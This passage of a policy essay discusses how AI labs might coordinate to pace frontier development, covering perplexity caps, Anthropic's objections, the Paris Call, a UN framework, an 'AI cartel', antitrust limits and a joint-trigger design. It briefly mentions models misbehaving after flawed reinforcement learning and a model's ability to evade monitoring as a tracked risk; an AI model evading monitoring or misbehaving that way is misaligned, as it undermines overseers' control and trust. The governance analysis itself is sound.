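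In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed defining a common limit in terms of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower numbers mean better prediction. Each lab would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and conceded, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

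Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argue that shared rules would keep careful labs from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

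Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures, offered to work on shared measures, and gave three reasons why perplexity alone would make a poor limit.

His most concrete objection is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted text almost equally well, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

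Kaplan also thinks a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the model's perplexity looks worse while the model stays just as strong. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

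Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open weight models, which anyone can download, ability at the same perplexity still rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best models. If the same holds for the leading labs, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially if a cap leads companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training.

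Half speed would still be a large change. Kaplan would rather track perplexity together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. This would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also give companies more figures to argue about. Barrett and Dannenberg's results support using a threshold that everyone can recognise, even a crude one. Perplexity would provide such a threshold only if outsiders could stop companies from manipulating it, so Kaplan's worry about cheating may be his most important objection.

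### The Paris Call and the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

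The promise of shared alerts could be useful, since with a working alert system Australia might have learned of OpenAI's Medicare breach sooner. But a company can sign the Paris Call without giving anything up, so signing doesn't count as acting first. Signing would also give Larkfield's chief executive little protection, since a competitor that had not signed could release a similar model the next day.

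Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A UN framework would have broad legitimacy and could include both the United States and China. But a year is too long for ministers who expect a rival to finish in four months, and negotiations among so many governments often take longer than planned.

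Governments could start with a narrower agreement. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the most feasible agreement with authoritarian countries is a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

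The easiest of these agreements would have little effect on the race. A ban on biological weapons work, for example, would still allow the foreign laboratory to finish its model.

### An "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspectors could tell civilian AI from military AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose a smaller group, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. Members might require military systems to run on distinct hardware, follow particular safety protocols or carry watermarks that others could verify.

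Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for approved systems and help cover compliance costs, while companies that stayed out could lose valuable markets. This is an advantage over the Paris Call, because it gives members something that outsiders lack.

The cartel could help the ministers judge the laboratory's intentions. If the laboratory's government had joined and the model carried no military markings, the ministers would have some reason to believe the model was for managing power stations, although a government could secretly break the rules. But the cartel would do nothing about Larkfield, whose model is an ordinary commercial product that criminals could use to attack a power network without involving any army.

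### What competition law allows

American law makes it safer for a company to slow down alone than with its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps it.

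Safety may not count as a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good for quality and safety as well as prices.

A company that sees a competitor pause and independently decides to do the same does not break this law, because the two have not made an agreement. Pachocki's proposal that labs individually adopt common limits may therefore fit the law better than a signed pact would. But it is harder to tell independent decisions from an agreement when executives make offers and reply to them in public.

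Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's statement that some safety talks would need a legal waiver as proof that he knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They say paying subscribers may have been harmed, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

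The lawsuit could discourage other companies from discussing a slowdown, even if a court decides that agreeing with a rival's essay is not an agreement to restrain trade. Larkfield's lawyers would probably advise its chief executive not to talk to competitors about slowing down, and companies need to have those conversations to form a coalition.

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust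 Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". An exemption is no easier to get in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

These critics have a point about legitimacy. A company that pauses alone usually hurts itself, which is some evidence that it is sincere, but when all the leading companies pause together, they may protect their lead from newcomers. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) asks why the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Acting together can therefore reduce companies' fear of losing customers while making outsiders more suspicious.

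Companies may not need an exemption from antitrust law. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the experts. Still, their suggestion is practical, because a group of labs could ask for a letter before making an agreement.

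### Designing a joint trigger

A joint trigger extends to a group of companies the kind of if-then commitment that individual companies have made. Suppose Larkfield and four competitors had signed one a year earlier. Under its terms, if two of three independent testing organisations confirm that any member's model can break into a power network, all five companies will begin withholding models with that ability within 72 hours and continue until the testers are satisfied with the safeguards.

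Signing an agreement early helps because nobody yet knows whose model will fail the test. Each company can ask what rule it would want if a competitor's model failed. Once Larkfield has its result, its competitors will want a strict rule and Larkfield will want a loose one.

The agreed line can differ from the point where the danger begins, as long as it is clear and crossing it brings a loss large enough to matter, such as exclusion from government contracts. The Montreal Protocol on ozone worked partly through such a loss, by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. It also started with modest cuts, which governments later deepened. A first limit on AI could similarly be one that most labs already meet, so that they gain experience checking each other before the limit becomes painful to meet.

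Shared verification would let companies trust the result without seeing one another's secrets. Each lab would give its models to the testers, who would report only whether a model had crossed the line. Sharing so little information with competitors might also reduce the legal risk. American nuclear power companies similarly founded an institute to inspect their plants after the Three Mile Island accident. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do this work if both companies had them run the same test.

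The trigger should also take effect unless members vote to stop it. If it needed unanimous approval, a single reluctant company could block it. If ten members each have an 80 percent chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all ten agree is 11 percent. If any six of the ten are enough, the chance rises to about 97 percent. Members who did not agree could still undercut the others, so every member would have to accept in advance that the decision is binding.

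A joint announcement would keep any one company from looking timid or alarmist. It would also be more convincing, just as the joint statement on cryptography was more convincing when two competitors reported similar findings. Because of the lawsuit, it may be safest for the testers or a government agency to make the announcement.

Compensation could persuade the company that would lose most. Larkfield expected a net loss of only 4 from withholding its model alone, so a payment of 5 would be enough, and the expected benefit to society was 210. Competitors probably shouldn't provide the money. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company can break competition law by paying a rival to keep a cheaper product off the market. A government fund would avoid that problem, but it would need to refuse payment to any company that built a dangerous model to be paid for withholding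 it.

None of this restrains the foreign laboratory unless its government joins, and that government may suspect that the limits are meant to keep it behind. Developing countries had a similar complaint about the ozone treaty, since they had done little to cause the damage. In 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund to help pay for the switch to safer chemicals, and China and India then joined.
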